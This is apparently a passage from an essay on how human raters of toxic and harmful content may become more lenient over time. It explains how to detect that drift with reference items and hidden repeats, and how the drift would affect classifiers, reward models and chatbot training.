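Average labels can hide such differences. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had three groups of Americans label the same 25,500 comments. One group was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the third was neither. The third group's odds of calling a comment toxic were within 5% of each of the other groups'. But for about 12% of comments, its average rating differed from that of either other group by at least one point on a four-point scale. These differences went in both directions, and a manager who watched only the overall flag rate would have missed them. Some of them must be due to chance, because each group's average came from only five ratings.

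Age and personality may matter too, though the evidence is limited. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, found different patterns of answers among 170 raters who judged only two posts. Their analysis does not show which group was more lenient.

New instructions can have a similar effect with the same staff. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), raters prompted to draw on their lived experience gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 in a control group.

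Adjusting for age, gender and ethnicity would not remove the problem, because raters with the same demographics can hold very different beliefs. It is better to follow the same raters over time and keep their instructions constant.

### How to detect an effect of exposure

Before a study of exposure begins, researchers could collect a bank of reference items and have experts who do not work in the queue label them. The bank should include violating, acceptable and borderline material.

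Each month, the company would mix a different random selection of these items into each rater's normal work, so the items in month six would be no milder on average than those in month one. The order should also be random and different for each rater. Otherwise, a run of severe items could push everyone's labels in the same direction at once. But the Estonian dataset's researchers point out that random order may have added to disagreements among their annotators, because each annotator saw the texts in a different context.

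Raters should label some reference items again later, without being told that they are repeats. Because the item and the rater are the same both times, a changed label can't come from a difference between items or between raters. But raters may remember their first answer, which would make them look more stable than they are, and the moral-repetition effect could make a familiar item seem milder. The study therefore also needs fresh reference items. If only the repeats get milder labels, the rater has grown used to those items rather than become more lenient in general.

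The company would also need a comparison group. As in the study of recruits suggested earlier, it would assign people at random, in this case to review either disturbing material or something neutral, such as spam. Suppose the threshold rises from 1.0 to 1.3 in the group reviewing disturbing material and from 1.0 to 1.1 in the neutral group. The shared rise of 0.1 probably reflects learning or policy changes, and the other 0.2 is the effect of the disturbing queue. That effect would include emotional desensitization and any contrast between the reference items and the severe items around them.

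The researchers should estimate the threshold and d′ separately. They could also record how long each decision takes, as Kern and colleagues suggest for detecting fatigue. A rater who has become careless will probably speed up, while one who has only become more lenient may not.

Such a study would need about 450 acceptable reference items at each of two times to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.0 to 1.3 in a single rater's threshold, using the formula based on wrongful flags. A team of 20 could supply the same total with about 23 items each at each time, if its members' thresholds changed by similar amounts. Hidden repeats would reduce the number further because the items would not vary.

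### Hidden repeats in practice

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used hidden repeats in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, with material that was at most irritating. Two of the researchers read 1,000 uses of "rather than" in natural language processing (NLP) papers and marked whether each one annoyed them. They worked in two batches on different days, and in each batch 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers.

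The first annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats, and the second to 67. The direction of the changes matters more than their number for detecting drift. Three of the first annotator's labels changed to "annoying" and four changed from it. Two of the second annotator's labels changed to "annoying" and none changed from it. These changes show no clear shift in one direction, but there were so few that the test could have missed a modest one.

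The first annotator had felt increasingly annoyed by the phrase, but neither the repeats nor the overall rate of "annoying" labels showed a net rise across the 1,000 items. This is another reason to be careful with moderators' own accounts of going numb.

The second annotator did change between batches, marking 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The hidden repeats could not have detected this, because each compared an early and a late label within the same batch. To detect change over months, a company would have to give annotators the same items again months later.

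In a separate set labeled later, the first annotator found 18% of uses from 2026 papers annoying, up from 12% in the original 1,000. The second annotator's rate fell from 8% to 5%. The two sets contained different uses, so some of the change may be due to chance. The average across both annotators rose only from about 10% to 11%, so a study of drift has to look at each rater as well as the team.

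### What a shift does to 10,000 labels

Suppose a safety rater with a d′ of 2.0 labels 10,000 model outputs, of which 1,000 are violating. With a threshold of 1.0, the rater labels about 2,269 outputs as violating, 841 correctly and 1,428 wrongly. If the threshold rises to 1.3, the total falls to about 1,629, with 758 correct and 871 wrong. Missed violations rise from 159 to 242.

Developers often collect three labels for each output and use the majority. If a rater catches a share p of violations and the three raters make mistakes independently, the majority catches:

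3p² − 2p³

| Who labels the outputs | Violations caught | Violations missed | Acceptable outputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, threshold 1.0 | 84% | 159 | 1,428 |
| One rater, threshold 1.3 | 76% | 242 | 871 |
| Majority of three, all at 1.0 | 93% | 68 | 608 |
| Majority of three, one at 1.3 | 91% | 90 | 459 |
| Majority of three, all at 1.3 | 85% | 147 | 237 |

When all three raters become more lenient, missed violations more than double, from 68 to 147, a larger relative increase than for a single rater. Three raters who have spent a year in the same queue could well have shifted together. Raters also probably tend to make mistakes on the same difficult outputs, in which case the majority would catch fewer violations than the table shows.

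### From labels to a classifier

A classifier trained on people's labels estimates the probability that a rater would call an output violating. If raters flag 60% of outputs of a certain kind, the best prediction for each is 0.60. If those outputs later seem 0.3 standard deviations milder to every rater, raters will flag only about 48% of them, and a classifier trained on the new labels will predict 0.48. Software that removes everything scored above 0.5 would go from removing all of those outputs to removing none.

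Random errors do much less damage than a shared shift because they go in both directions and largely cancel out. Suppose each rater's threshold differs from the correct one by a shared shift of 0.3 plus a random individual error with a standard deviation of 0.3. Across 100 raters, the average individual error has a standard deviation of 0.3/√100, or 0.03, but the shared shift stays at 0.3 however many raters there are.

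Models trained on these labels show something similar. Kern and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language model, separately on the labels from each of the five layouts, then ran the resulting classifiers on new tweets. The table gives agreement about offensive language, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

| Layouts compared | Agreement between people's majority labels | Agreement between trained models |
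|---|---|---|
| One-screen layout and each of the others | 0.63–0.66 | 0.68–0.75 |
| The other four with one another | 0.70–0.74 | 0.86–0.90 |

Training seems to have removed much of the random disagreement among the four similar layouts, but the one-screen layout still differed from them. For hate speech, however, all the models agreed with one another about equally well.

A commercial system may also reflect its raters' views. Sap and colleagues studied Perspective, a toxicity detector that news sites use, and found that its scores for anti-Black posts matched the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs better than those of other people. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not trace it to particular raters in the training data.

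A shifted threshold is easier to repair than a reduced ability to tell violations from acceptable outputs. Kumar and colleagues found that choosing a separate cutoff on Perspective's score for each person improved its accuracy by 86% on average. A developer who knew that labels had become more lenient could likewise lower the classifier's cutoff without retraining it, but would need reference labels from before the shift to know how far to lower it. If the raters had become worse at telling violations from acceptable outputs, changing the cutoff would not restore the information missing from their labels.

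### From preferences to a chatbot

Chatbots also learn from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. A developer uses the choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a score, and then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score well. In the standard method, the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

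P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two disturbing responses both come to seem 0.3 standard deviations milder to a rater, the rater's choice between them should stay the same, so this drift would do no harm. But a polite refusal isn't disturbing to begin with, so it can't come to seem milder. A rater who compares a refusal with a helpful but harmful answer might therefore choose the harmful answer more often as their reaction to it fades. A reward model trained on these choices would then score such answers higher.

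It is less certain how strongly raters' tastes affect the finished chatbot. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that raters of preference data favored responses containing "rather than", and that several reward models scored such responses higher. The researchers suspect this is why the phrase has become so common in AI writing. But when they tested Tülu 3 8B, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training, the phrase was no more common after preference training than before.

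### The labels people still supply

Models now do much of the rating that people used to do. Zamaraeva and colleagues examined four preference datasets. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o rated two of them, with about 331,000 pairs of responses, and people rated the other two, with about 29,000 pairs, or 8% of the total. These datasets cover general qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, so the share rated by people may differ for safety labels.

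People still supply some safety labels in 2026. For example, local raters judge culturally sensitive responses, experts provide answers for narrow types of harm, contractors check Meta's AI models, moderators decide on the hardest posts, and red-teamers judge their own attempts.

These labels are fewer, but each can have more influence because developers use some of them to check the models that label everything else. Zamaraeva and colleagues ran a small check of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol rated which of two alternatives an author favored, and one annotator then judged 80 of the cases without seeing the model's ratings. The annotator and the model agreed in 78% of those cases on whether the author favored the rejected alternative.

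If a safety rater did the same kind of check after becoming more lenient, some of the model's correct flags would look like false alarms. If a developer then adjusted the model to match the rater's judgments, the model would apply that one person's threshold to every output it rated.

Having raters review labels suggested by a language model can also hide drift. Kern and colleagues expected this kind of review to become more common and warned that raters might rely too much on the suggestions. A rater who accepts nearly every suggestion will give a hidden repeat the same label whenever the model does, even if their own threshold has moved far. Reference items should therefore appear without a suggested label.
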